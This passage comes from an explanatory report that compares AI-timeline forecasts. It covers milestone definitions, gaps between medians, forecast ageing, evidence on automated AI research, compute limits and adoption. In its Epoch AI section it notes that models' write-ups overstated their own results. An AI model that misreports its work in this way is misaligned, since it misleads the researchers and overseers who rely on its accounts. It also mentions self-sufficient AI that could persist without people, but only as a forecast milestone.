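The individual forecasters put a surprisingly small gap between very different milestones. Cotra expects to wait only about 60% longer for production parity than for AI research parity. Production parity requires machines that can mine ore, build factories and run power stations, whereas AI research parity requires only an AI that is good at computer work inside one company.

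Her reason is that automated researchers would do much of the remaining work. At research parity, an AI company would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands, and she expects them to reach research supremacy within another year. The resulting AI could probably learn new skills, including how to operate robots, from far less data than today's systems need. After that, AI production would mostly require putting the AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control.

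People who doubt this should expect a much larger gap between the same two milestones. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that skeptics often accept that AI research may soon be automated, but think an SAR would still be held up by things outside its control, such as collecting data about other kinds of work. METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic only concerns AI research, so it doesn't bear on this objection. The gap between two definitions therefore depends on the forecaster, and Kokotajlo's one year between AC and TED-AI can't be used to convert a skeptic's date.

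Even for one forecaster, much of the gap between AC and TED-AI rests on judgment that no data directly support. In January 2026, Lifland's personal date for AC was about a year and a half later than his model's, and his date for TED-AI was a year and a half earlier. The model's dates must therefore have been about six years apart. He cut the gap to three years because the model left out AI's effect on chip-making and the wider economy. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast in August, capped the time from AC to TED-AI at two, five or ten years in three-quarters of his simulations, and Lifland and colleagues say he did so for the same reason. He also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations, to allow for slow steps the model might have missed.

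The gap between the Metaculus medians for weakly general AI and general AI has also changed, although the questions have not. It was five years and eight months in October 2025, four years and eight months in June 2026, and only about three years soon afterwards. The gap shrank as forecasters came to expect faster progress.

### Smaller changes of definition

Cotra writes that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median wait. For example, she expected AI to reach her milestone of adequacy at AI research within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. Her forecast for when AI would "do AI research on its own" could therefore have been about two, four or five years, depending on which milestone the phrase meant.

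A stricter threshold doesn't always change the forecast so much. Greenblatt gave a 30% chance of AI research parity by the end of 2028 and about 26% for full automation, which he took to mean that losing all the people would slow research by only about 5%. Full automation is a far higher standard than parity, but his probability for it is only about four percentage points lower, presumably because he expects AI to improve very quickly once it reaches parity.

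Even within programming, the length of task that AI can complete depends on the kind of task. Greenblatt estimated that in March 2026, AI could succeed half the time at software projects that would take a person between a month and several years, provided that the results were easy to check and the work needed no new ideas. An AI can write its own tests for such a project and keep correcting its mistakes until its work passes them. He thought the 50% time horizon was about 20 times as long on these projects as on METR's tasks, up from the roughly four times he had previously expected.

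A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings. Greenblatt estimates that horizons doubled about every three and a half months in 2025. At that rate, AI would reach any given horizon about 15 months later on METR's tasks than on the easily checked ones. At METR's long-run rate, the delay would be more than two years. Two people who agree about everything else could therefore give quite different dates for "AI that can do a month of programming" if one pictures a well-specified compiler and the other a vague customer request.

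Forecasts also depend on the required success rate. For the end of 2026, Greenblatt predicted a 50% horizon of years to decades on the easily checked projects, but a 90% horizon of more like hours or days. Most milestone definitions don't specify a success rate.

### What a gap between medians measures

The gap between a forecaster's medians for two milestones can differ from the time they expect to pass between those milestones. Greenblatt's median for TED-AI is around mid-2034, about three and a half years after his median for AI research parity. But if research parity arrives before 2035, he expects TED-AI to follow in about 1.75 years.

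This can happen because each stage has a small chance of taking a very long time. Suppose research parity is equally likely to take 3, 5 or 12 years, and the next stage is equally likely to take another 1, 2 or 6. The possible totals are 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 11, 13, 14 and 18 years. The median is 5 years for parity and 9 for the total, a gap of 4 years, even though the median wait between the milestones is 2. Greenblatt also thinks the stages are linked. If research parity comes early, AI is probably progressing quickly, so the next stage should be short too.

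The gap between medians is still the right quantity for comparing published dates, because forecasters publish medians. But planning around that gap would be a mistake. A government that expected to have three and a half years after AI research parity to prepare for TED-AI might have half that time.

### Why the researchers' gap is 69 years

The researchers expected the wait for FAOL to be 3.9 times as long as the wait for HLMI, which is almost the same ratio as on Metaculus. Their gap of 69 years between the two is far larger than the gaps of one to four years between other milestones, but it depends on how far away they expected HLMI to be. If they had expected HLMI in one year, the same ratio would have put FAOL only about three years after it.

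The gap is large in years mostly because the researchers expected a long wait for either milestone. If the longer wait is 1.5 times the shorter one, the gap is one year when the shorter wait is two years, and 12 years when it is 24. It is therefore safer to apply the ratio to another forecaster than the number of years, though even the ratio depends on whether that forecaster thinks automated research will speed up everything else.

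General AI has harder tests than weakly general AI, whereas HLMI and FAOL describe nearly the same machines. The survey could still produce a gap between HLMI and FAOL because no researcher answered both questions. Lifland or Cotra would notice if they dated nearly identical milestones decades apart. But the gaps between a single forecaster's dates may be a little too small, because the forecaster may keep the second date close to the first.

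The 69-year gap thus measures how differently people can interpret nearly the same milestone, and is weak evidence of how much longer a harder milestone would take.

### Converting LEAP's date

Some differences between dates have nothing to do with what the AI can do. LEAP's median of 2050, for example, is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought 80% likely. Let F(t) be the chance of arrival by year t if it happens before 2100. The overall chance of arrival by year t is then 0.8 × F(t), and the unconditional median is the year in which

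0.8 × F(t) = 0.5, so F(t) = 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625

The experts' conditional 50% date is 2050 and their 75% date is 2065. The unconditional median is the date at which the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, halfway between 50% and 75%. That is about 2057 if the probability is spread evenly over the 15 years. If more of it falls in the earlier years, the median is closer to 2056.

The result is fairly sensitive to the 80% figure. With a 90% chance of arrival before 2100, the same method gives 2053, and with 70% it gives about 2063. At 60%, the median falls outside the published quartiles, so the method needs a guess about the shape of the tail.

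A bigger weakness is that the two medians may come from different people. Here are three invented experts whose middle answers are the same as LEAP's:

| Expert | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Median if it arrives | Unconditional median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 100% | 2065 | 2065 |
| Eve | 80% | 2050 | 2057 |
| Finn | 40% | 2035 | None before 2100 |

The shortcut gives 2057, but the middle expert's unconditional median is 2065. If Dana and Finn swapped their conditional dates, the shortcut would be exactly right. We would need the individual answers to tell which case is closer to LEAP's.

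If the superforecasters' dates have about the same spread as the experts', the same shortcut moves their median from 2047 to around 2054. In both cases the conversion makes the date about seven years later, which widens the gap between LEAP and Anthropic.

The AI Futures Project's assumption of no deliberate slowdown is harder to remove, because doing so requires a forecast of what governments and companies will do, which the project doesn't provide. Greenblatt doesn't provide one either. His dates allow for ordinary regulation but mostly leave out aggressive government action to slow AI down, and he says leaving it out may be a mistake.

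### Modes, medians and "as early as"

*AI 2027*, which has only one year in its title, is the best-known case of confusion between a mode and a median. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* did give both of Kokotajlo's dates when the scenario came out, and it mentioned that other authors had later medians.

Lifland's median for AGI at the time was 2031. By January 2026, it had moved to January 2035, a shift of about three and a half years. Anyone who took the scenario's date as his median would have calculated a shift of seven and a half years. According to the AI Futures Project, some newspapers also mistook the newer model's output for Kokotajlo's view, because the project's website displayed the model with Lifland's settings by default. They were therefore comparing one person's most likely year with a different person's model output.

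The project's members haven't always distinguished between these terms. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario was meant to show what the authors thought most likely, but that one could debate "whether that means the median or the mode".

Wording such as "as early as" can move a date even further. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published more than a median for AC:

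| Forecaster | 10% date | Median | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland could truthfully have told a journalist either that AC might come as early as mid-2027 or that he wasn't confident of seeing it before 2070. Counting from August 2026, Kokotajlo's median date was three times as far away as his 10% date. Lifland's median was four times as far away as his 10% date, and Halstead's was nearly six times as far.

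Amodei said in October 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, then about 20 months away. That date is not comparable with a survey's median, but these ratios give a rough way to estimate his median from it. If he meant a 10% chance and his uncertainty had a similar shape, his median would have been between late 2029 and 2034. His statements in 2026 suggest a median around 2028, so either he had meant considerably more than 10% or he became more confident.

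The wording of a forecast can also make it look too late. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss self-sufficient AI, which could keep itself running and growing if every person died. Cotra thinks such AI is more likely than not within ten years. Ten years is evidently a period she is comfortable with rather than her median, because her median for AI production parity, which should be at least as hard to reach, is mid-2032. Reading the ten years as a median would put her forecast for self-sufficient AI in the mid-2030s.

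### How quickly a forecast ages

Published forecasts also differ in age. The best way to estimate how much that matters is to look at people who answered the same question twice. The AI Futures Project has collected past AGI medians from Kokotajlo and Lifland, and these pairs are each about a year apart:

| Forecaster | First forecast | Second forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2027, in January 2024 | 2027, in January 2025 | None |
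| Kokotajlo | 2027, in January 2025 | December 2030, in January 2026 | 3.5 years later |
| Lifland | 2038, in January 2024 | 2032, in December 2024 | 6 years earlier |
| Lifland | 2032, in December 2024 | January 2035, in January 2026 | 2.5 years later |

Over a year, the forecasters' dates moved by three years on average, sometimes earlier and sometimes later. Kokotajlo's expected wait doubled during 2025, from about two and a half years to five, while Lifland's halved during 2024. By April 2026 both had moved their dates about a year and a half earlier. Four pairs of forecasts from two colleagues aren't much evidence, but the Metaculus median for general AI moved by a similar amount, 31 months, between October 2025 and mid-2026.

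A forecast can go out of date quickly. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted that the best AI would have a 50% time horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be no more than about 40 hours. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6's was already about 12 hours. Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives her revised guess for the end of the year as over 100 hours. At the long-run rate she had started from, going from 24 hours to 100 would take a little over a year, so she raised her forecast by more than a year's worth of progress after about a month of news.

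Her estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026 hardly changed. She said 10% in January, began to think that was too high after hearing from other forecasters, and then returned to about 10%. In early 2026, Greenblatt nearly doubled his estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2028, from about 15%. He also moved somewhat toward later dates in the week before he published, simply from thinking about it more. Some of the change in anyone's dates is therefore noise rather than a response to events.

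An old survey seems to be a better guide to what a group thinks now than an old interview is to what one person thinks now, because changes within a group partly cancel out. LEAP asked 264 experts and superforecasters about AI's impact by 2040 in the summer of 2025 and again nine months later. On the ten-level scale, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one, while the experts' average rose by only 0.2. The question was about impact rather than dates, so these changes can't be converted into years.

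The record of a single person's dates can mix different milestones. In the AI Futures Project's history, Kokotajlo's AGI median falls from 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 that November. The first date is a rough conversion of his 40% chance of HLMI by 2040. The second comes from his statement that there was about a 50% chance of the "point of no return" happening by 2030. Humanity might pass such a point before AI could do every job, so some of the drop probably came from the change of milestone.

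The simplest way to account for a forecast's age is to compare it with one made at about the same time. Anthropic made its forecast of late 2026 or early 2027 in March 2025, more than a year before LEAP's forecast of 2050. Amodei's June 2026 statement is a fairer comparison because it came only weeks after the LEAP survey closed.

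## Comparisons that keep the milestone and change the forecaster

In spring 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave dates for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). They had much the same evidence, and Kokotajlo and Lifland had commented on an earlier forecast of Greenblatt's, so the differences between their dates mostly reflect real disagreement.

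| Forecaster | Median for TED-AI | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Mid-2029 | 3 years |
| Lifland | Mid-2033 | 7 years |
| Greenblatt | Mid-2034 | 8 years |

Greenblatt thought the AI Futures Project's test for TED-AI, which concerns remote jobs, was a little easier than the group had intended. He added the condition that an employer should prefer the AI to the top human expert in any important field of remote research. This change could account for all of the one-year gap between his forecast and Lifland's, but not for much of the five-year gap between his and Kokotajlo's, because Kokotajlo and Lifland differ by four years on identical wording.

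### The closest matches

Anthropic forecasts powerful AI rather than TED-AI. Greenblatt places powerful AI halfway between two milestones in *AI 2027*, an AI that can take over AI research and one that can take over all remote work. TED-AI is close to the second, so powerful AI should come somewhat earlier than TED-AI. A rough estimate of the gap is half the time each forecaster expects between automated coding (or, for Greenblatt, AI research parity) and TED-AI.

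In the next table, Amodei's date is mid-2028, the end of the window he called "likely" in June. The date for LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, is about 2057, its median after allowing for the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century.

| Forecasts compared | Gap | What the definitions could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei on powerful AI, Kokotajlo on TED-AI | 1 year | About 6 months |
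| Amodei on powerful AI, Lifland on TED-AI | 5 years | About 1.5 years |
| Amodei on powerful AI, Greenblatt on TED-AI | 6 years | Just under 2 years |
| Greenblatt on TED-AI, LEAP experts on LEAP AGI | 23 years | Perhaps 5 years |
| Kokotajlo on TED-AI, LEAP experts on LEAP AGI | 28 years | Perhaps 5 years |

So Amodei and Kokotajlo hardly disagreed, while Greenblatt and the LEAP experts disagreed by almost two decades. The five-year allowance for LEAP is generous. LEAP AGI has to be on sale, cover every desk occupation and convince most of a panel, and each requirement could delay it. But it only has to beat a professional at the 90th percentile, so on skill alone it should arrive before TED-AI.

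LEAP's cost limit, 500% of the human cost, probably makes little difference. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, podcast host Rob Wiblin's July review of the year's evidence, cites a Redwood Research analysis of the tasks in METR's time-horizon tests. AI completed them for about 3% of the human cost, even as the tasks got longer.

By November the order had changed. Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, a forecast at least as bold as Amodei's in June for an easier milestone. Mowshowitz read the same evidence and disagreed with them slightly about the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). They thought it was likely to arrive in 2027, while he put the chance at under 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if there were no slowdown and nobody had come close to SAR by the end of 2028.

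### Powerful AI by early 2027: 6% or 50%

The cleanest comparison keeps both the milestone and the deadline the same. In a November 2025 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gave powerful AI about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027 and took Anthropic's forecast to mean about 50%. Odds show the size of the disagreement better than percentages do, since 6% is about 1 to 16 and 50% is even odds.

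However, Anthropic never endorsed the 50%. If it had meant 25%, its odds would have been about five times Greenblatt's rather than 16 times. Greenblatt also knew of no one at Anthropic besides Amodei and Jack Clark with dates this early, though he thought many of their colleagues expected powerful AI only somewhat later. But his 6% already gave some weight to the opinions of people with very early dates, so his own reasoning must have pointed to a lower number.

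He wanted to be able to tell before 2027 who was right, so he wrote out the schedule that Anthropic ought to expect. In *AI 2027*, powerful AI arrives in September 2027, and he judged that real progress in October 2025 matched the scenario's June 2025. The scenario's remaining 27 months therefore had to fit into the 17 months before March 2027, which is about 60% as long.

The schedule starts with research engineers working 1.3 times as fast as they would without AI, which Greenblatt thought was probably too high. By June 2026, AI would usually be able to complete a large self-contained job, such as writing efficient software to run a Chinese model on Amazon's chips, and leave it ready for use. By September, it would be able to do 90% of the tasks that take an engineer a few weeks and, with a bit of management, the job of a junior research engineer. It would still fail at many things that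 only the best engineers can do in a week. By December, it would no longer have those weaknesses.

Someone who gives powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving by early 2027 has to spread that probability over many months. Greenblatt estimated that more than 25 of those 50 percentage points should fall before October 2026. When October came without powerful AI, such a person should have lowered their forecast from 50% to a third or less, even without other evidence for a later date.

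### The trend argument

Greenblatt's main objection was that the schedule required progress much faster than the trend. METR's data pointed to a 50% time horizon of about 16 hours at the end of 2026. He guessed that AI could manage tasks only half as long inside an AI company, where the work is messier than METR's tests. That gives about eight hours, or one working day, in the month when the schedule had AI doing virtually all research engineering.

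The schedule's starting point was a horizon of 1.5 hours inside the company in October 2025. This table counts September's "many months" as four.

| Forecast | Horizon | Doublings since October 2025 | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule, March 2026 | 1 day | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Schedule, June 2026 | 2 weeks | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| Schedule, September 2026 | 4 months | 8.8 | 1.3 |
| Greenblatt, December 2026 | About 1 day | 2.4 | 5.8 |

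METR's recent rate is about one doubling every four months, so the schedule needed two to three times that pace, starting at once.

Greenblatt also expected delays that a time horizon doesn't measure. METR compares AI with good engineers, but automating all the engineering at an AI company means beating the best ones at the hardest tasks. AI has often taken more than a year to get from beating decent professionals to beating all of them. Full automation would also require many unusual, awkward skills that most tasks don't. He thought powerful AI might take another one to four years after AI had automated engineering.

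### How his replies to objections have fared

Greenblatt said that making engineers ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70% faster. He was answering a possible objection that AI would speed up research long before it did all the engineering. A year later, Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was making progress 70% faster. By Greenblatt's reckoning, that would require engineers to be about ten times as fast, and he had given that a 15% chance of happening by the end of 2026. If Lifland and colleagues are right, either engineers have already become that fast or AI is helping with much more than engineering.

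Another objection was that each doubling of the time horizon might come faster than the last. He thought that for the schedule to hold, this speed-up would have to start within the next two doublings and at almost full strength, which seemed unlikely. In April 2026 he concluded that it had already begun, earlier than he had expected, for software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. If an AI can find and fix all its own mistakes on such tasks, there is no obvious limit to the length of the projects it can finish. He did not extend this conclusion to messier work.

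Greenblatt also doubted that a breakthrough would come in time. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, he thought that automating AI research before 2028 would probably take a large one, and that such breakthroughs in automated software engineering had historically come roughly once a decade. Wiblin looked for a breakthrough behind the sudden improvement in coding agents in late 2025 and couldn't find one. Developers had used more data and computing power, and the agents had become less likely to fail at each step of a long task. So Greenblatt was right not to count on a breakthrough, but AI improved more than he expected without one.

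He liked the simplest objection best, which was that AI could barely do software engineering on its own 18 months earlier and was now decent at it, so another 18 months might be enough. He admitted that METR's trend had been used to make predictions for only a short time and could be misleading, and this was one reason he took a tenfold speed-up of engineers by the end of 2026 seriously at all.

### What happened in 2026

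Greenblatt expected December 2026 to look the way the schedule describes March 2026, with AI usually completing tasks of nearly a day and engineers working 1.75 times as fast. Events in 2026 have surprised other careful forecasters too. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026*, Ajeya Cotra scored her January predictions five months early. She had thought that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal this year, but by summer that prediction had more or less failed.

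Mid-2026 is a good time to compare the two forecasts, because METR's tests could still give a rough measurement.

| | Schedule for June 2026 | Greenblatt's expectation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI usually completes inside the company | 80 hours | About 4 hours | 6–12 hours |
| Speed of research engineers | Almost 3 times | Under 1.75 times | 2.75–4 times |

The 6–12 hours are half the 12–24 hours that Wiblin gives for the best models on METR's tasks. Counting in doublings, this is between a seventh and just over a third of the way from Greenblatt's own forecast to the schedule he wrote for Anthropic. AI was ahead of his forecast but still much closer to it than to the schedule.

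Engineers' speed is evidence in the other direction, if Anthropic's figures are right. The company's *When AI builds itself* reports a March poll of 130 research staff, in which the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic's engineers were also merging eight times as many lines of code a day, though the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain.

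In July, METR (2026) worked out what the eightfold figure could mean. In one scenario, extra code is of little use unless people do more of everything else too. AI then has to make coding at least 23 times as fast to produce eight times the code, and researchers' overall productivity rises to 2.75 times its earlier level, close to the schedule's figure for June.

Greenblatt had said that if both halves of the schedule came true by June, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 only to about 15%, and his median would be the start of 2031. Even after eight months of such rapid progress, his forecast would have been almost four years later than Anthropic's. Much of the disagreement was evidently about how long it takes to get from very fast engineering to powerful AI.

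The evidence was mixed, and by April he had nearly doubled his estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, to about 26%. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he wrote that a genuine fourfold gain would radically shorten his timelines. He meant a gain as valuable to Anthropic as having every technical employee, without AI, get four hours of work done in each hour. METR's November report is evidence of a gain at least that large, so his current dates are probably earlier than those he gave in April.

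One forecast from Anthropic is similar enough to compare with Greenblatt's 26%. According to X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026), Jack Clark gave a chance of over 60% in May for the same milestone and deadline. Clark's odds were at least four times Greenblatt's. That is a serious disagreement, but smaller than the one between 6% and 50%.

### Whether automated research speeds up progress

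Most people with dates in 2027 expect AI to speed up the research that produces better AI. Cotra makes the strongest version of this argument. If AI has already doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, better AI should raise it further, and extrapolating this leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's evidence is strong that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate that progress would then keep accelerating, because that depends on whether each improvement in AI is enough to produce the next one without more chips.

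Tadepalli doubts that AI explains most of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. A company whose researchers have become more productive would naturally give them more chips to experiment with. In a model of Greenblatt's, doubling the usual growth rate of computing power for experiments makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

The staff's reported 12-fold speed-up comes from informal polls answered with emoji. Tadepalli finds even a sevenfold speed-up hard to believe, because it would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the latest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2, the median answer was 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their team's computing power. From these answers, Tadepalli calculates that the latest models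 make researchers only about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress 1.10–1.12 times as fast.

Multiplying the two effects gives about 1.4, which is well short of METR's main estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic. It does match the 1.4 that METR found when it included models from all developers. Tadepalli's explanation therefore works if Anthropic's own trend exaggerates the acceleration, but otherwise AI must be helping more than OpenAI's researchers think. (OpenAI's question also compared new AI with slightly older AI, so it leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave.)

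Google DeepMind is the best counterexample to the idea that automation is already speeding up AI progress. According to Decrypt, the company reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that the model's documentation lists DeepMind's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. FutureSearch gives about a 31% chance that DeepMind will report crossing one of them before the end of 2027.

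Even so, DeepMind's models have caught up with its rivals'. Tadepalli takes this as evidence that a company doesn't need much help from AI to stay at the frontier. But in an interview published on November 29, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International (2026) reported this in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

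The interview and the October report can both be accurate. If ideas get harder to find as quickly as AI gets better at finding them, AI can do much of the work while progress continues at its old pace. A researcher told Wiblin that some things that took a year of a doctorate a decade ago now take an afternoon, mainly because of shared code. That 365-fold speedup on those tasks had only kept AI progress roughly constant. Things may also have changed between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely.

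Epoch AI tested the hardest part of AI R&D in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and spent thousands of dollars on their experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method.

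Epoch AI's result is good evidence that last summer's models were poor at having new ideas. It is weaker evidence against an acceleration. Greenblatt believes that much AI progress comes from fairly unexciting research, which very fast engineers with mediocre taste could speed up a lot while people supplied the ideas. But SAR requires the taste of the best researchers, so the result counts more against SAR in 2027 than against METR's finding.

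Anthropic has some evidence on taste too. Mythos suggested a better direction in 64% of cases where Anthropic's researchers had gone in the wrong direction, and in 20% of cases where they thought they had chosen well. If researchers go wrong in one case out of ten, its suggestion would be better in about 24% of all cases. Wiblin points out that AI also judged which direction was better.

### Whether success on checkable tasks carries over

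AI does best on checkable work partly because developers can train it on such problems and partly because it can check its own answers. Greenblatt thinks the second advantage matters more. He estimates that performance drops a lot when the AI can't easily check its own answers, and that the further drop when developers can't check them in training either is much smaller.

In his own experiments, AI did roughly 3 to 12 months of useful work on large software projects that were easy to check, but with the same setup it made between a few days' and just over a week's worth of progress on a hard AI research task. It was bad at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue, and it spent most of its time on small adjustments. He thinks this kind of taste improves much more slowly than the general ability to work as an agent.

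The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel used to side with the skeptics, and earlier this year he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, says that AI's progress in checkable fields has changed his mind. He now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Skeptics dispute the steps from checkable fields to AI research and then to every other field. A mathematical proof is right or wrong, but an AI research idea may need an expensive experiment to test it, and most professions have no such test.

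Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. Wiblin collects some of the best evidence on the open-ended side:

- In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation of running a vending machine, the best models went from finishing with about $1,000 to about $10,000 in a year. The people who built it think a good human player could make over $60,000.
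- An AI called Mona ran a real café in Stockholm. It hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.
- On AA-Briefcase, which sets a month of messy office work, Claude Fable 5 did everything required in only about 3% of tasks.

None of these tests shows whether the gap between checkable and open-ended work is growing. Wiblin considers this one of the most important questions in AI forecasting, and it remains unanswered because nobody has a common scale for the two kinds of task. A tenfold gain on Vending-Bench in a year isn't obviously slower than progress in programming. The steep rise in Remote Labor Index scores also suggests AI is improving very quickly at some ordinary paid work.

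Even so, AI can have a high average score and still be unable to do some jobs at all. Wiblin reports METR's rule of thumb that when AI has a 50% success rate on a set of tasks, it always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. More attempts help with the tasks it sometimes completes, but an employer who wants to replace a whole team still needs someone for the tasks it always fails. These failures would delay LEAP AGI, which has to cover every desk occupation, much more than SAR, which covers only AI research.

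### Whether compute growth will last

Most early forecasts depend on computing power growing for the next few years, but not on it growing quickly beyond 2030. The money for that seems to be available. Wiblin estimated in July that the largest technology companies would invest about $600 billion in AI this year, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for a combined yearly revenue rate of more than $200 billion by December. The rent for an Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip, had risen 50% since coding agents took off, although chips normally get cheaper as they age.

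Factories are a harder limit, because the number of machines that print the most advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year. AI companies have grown much faster, partly by taking chips and memory that would otherwise have gone into phones, games consoles and ordinary computers. Wiblin expects this to stop working by around 2030, when AI will be using a huge share of what the factories make.

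There are signs of this already. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. AI orders can at most double their share of available memory capacity, because they already take about half of it, according to an estimate by the market researcher IDC reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Android Authority, 2026).

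Slower growth in computing power would delay milestones directly, and it would also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need chips to test better algorithms. Suppose a milestone needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. At the recent growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, it is just under three years away. If computing power grew only 1.5-fold a year while algorithms still improved threefold, it would be 4.6 years away. If algorithmic improvement also slowed to twofold a year, it would be 6.3 years away.

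This is one reason a forecaster can sensibly give the milestone a high chance of arriving in the next few years and still have a long tail of late dates. If AI automates its own research before the chip supply tightens, the limit may not matter much. If it doesn't, the same amount of progress will take longer in the 2030s than it does now.

### Whether institutions set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI will be transformative and will keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they don't assume this leads to superintelligence. But they argue that people and organizations change slowly, and that this will determine when AI's effects arrive. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic AI still has to change its procedures, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

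This argument applies most directly to transformative AI, which forecasters define by its effects. It applies much less to powerful AI or SAR, because an AI company doesn't need anyone's permission to automate its own research. Amodei also expects the effects of powerful AI to lag behind its arrival, so the disagreement is about how long the lag will be, which neither side can determine from a benchmark.

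Revenue growth is some evidence that adoption can be fast. According to Wiblin's figures, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was growing at an annual rate of 700% in the first half of 2026. But much of the demand has come from programmers, who can install a new tool in minutes and see at once whether it works, so hospitals and courts will be a better test of how fast adoption can be.

Institutions could still delay powerful AI indirectly. Wiblin reckons that this year's investment will need about $600 billion a year in revenue to earn a good return. If most businesses adopt AI too slowly to generate that revenue, investors will fund fewer chips and AI's abilities will improve more slowly. Governments or companies could also slow AI down deliberately, which most of the early forecasts explicitly leave out.

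### What nobody can settle yet

Wiblin's own dates moved about a year earlier in the first half of 2026. In July he thought fully automated AI research was imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028, but saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s. He is partly unsure how many skills AI needs before it can improve itself without people. It might have to match the most brilliant researchers, or many fast copies that are merely adequate at parts of the job might be enough. He said he had no better idea of the answer than he had a year earlier. Current methods may also be bad at teaching something essential, such as learning from a few examples in an unfamiliar field.

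He quotes Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works for the US government, who wrote in March that "we no longer have strong quantitative indicators that transformative AI isn't coming soon". Christiano thought existing trends were consistent with a wait of one to four years, which is a weaker claim than saying they predict one. The same trend can fit both 2028 and 2035 if nobody knows what level of ability the milestone requires.

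The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Broad timelines* that people should accept this uncertainty and plan for a wide range of dates, rather than choosing between a short timeline and a long one. Some forecasters already give wide ranges. In Lifland's August forecast for the Automated Coder, the easiest of the AI Futures Project's milestones, the 10% and 90% dates were more than 40 years apart.
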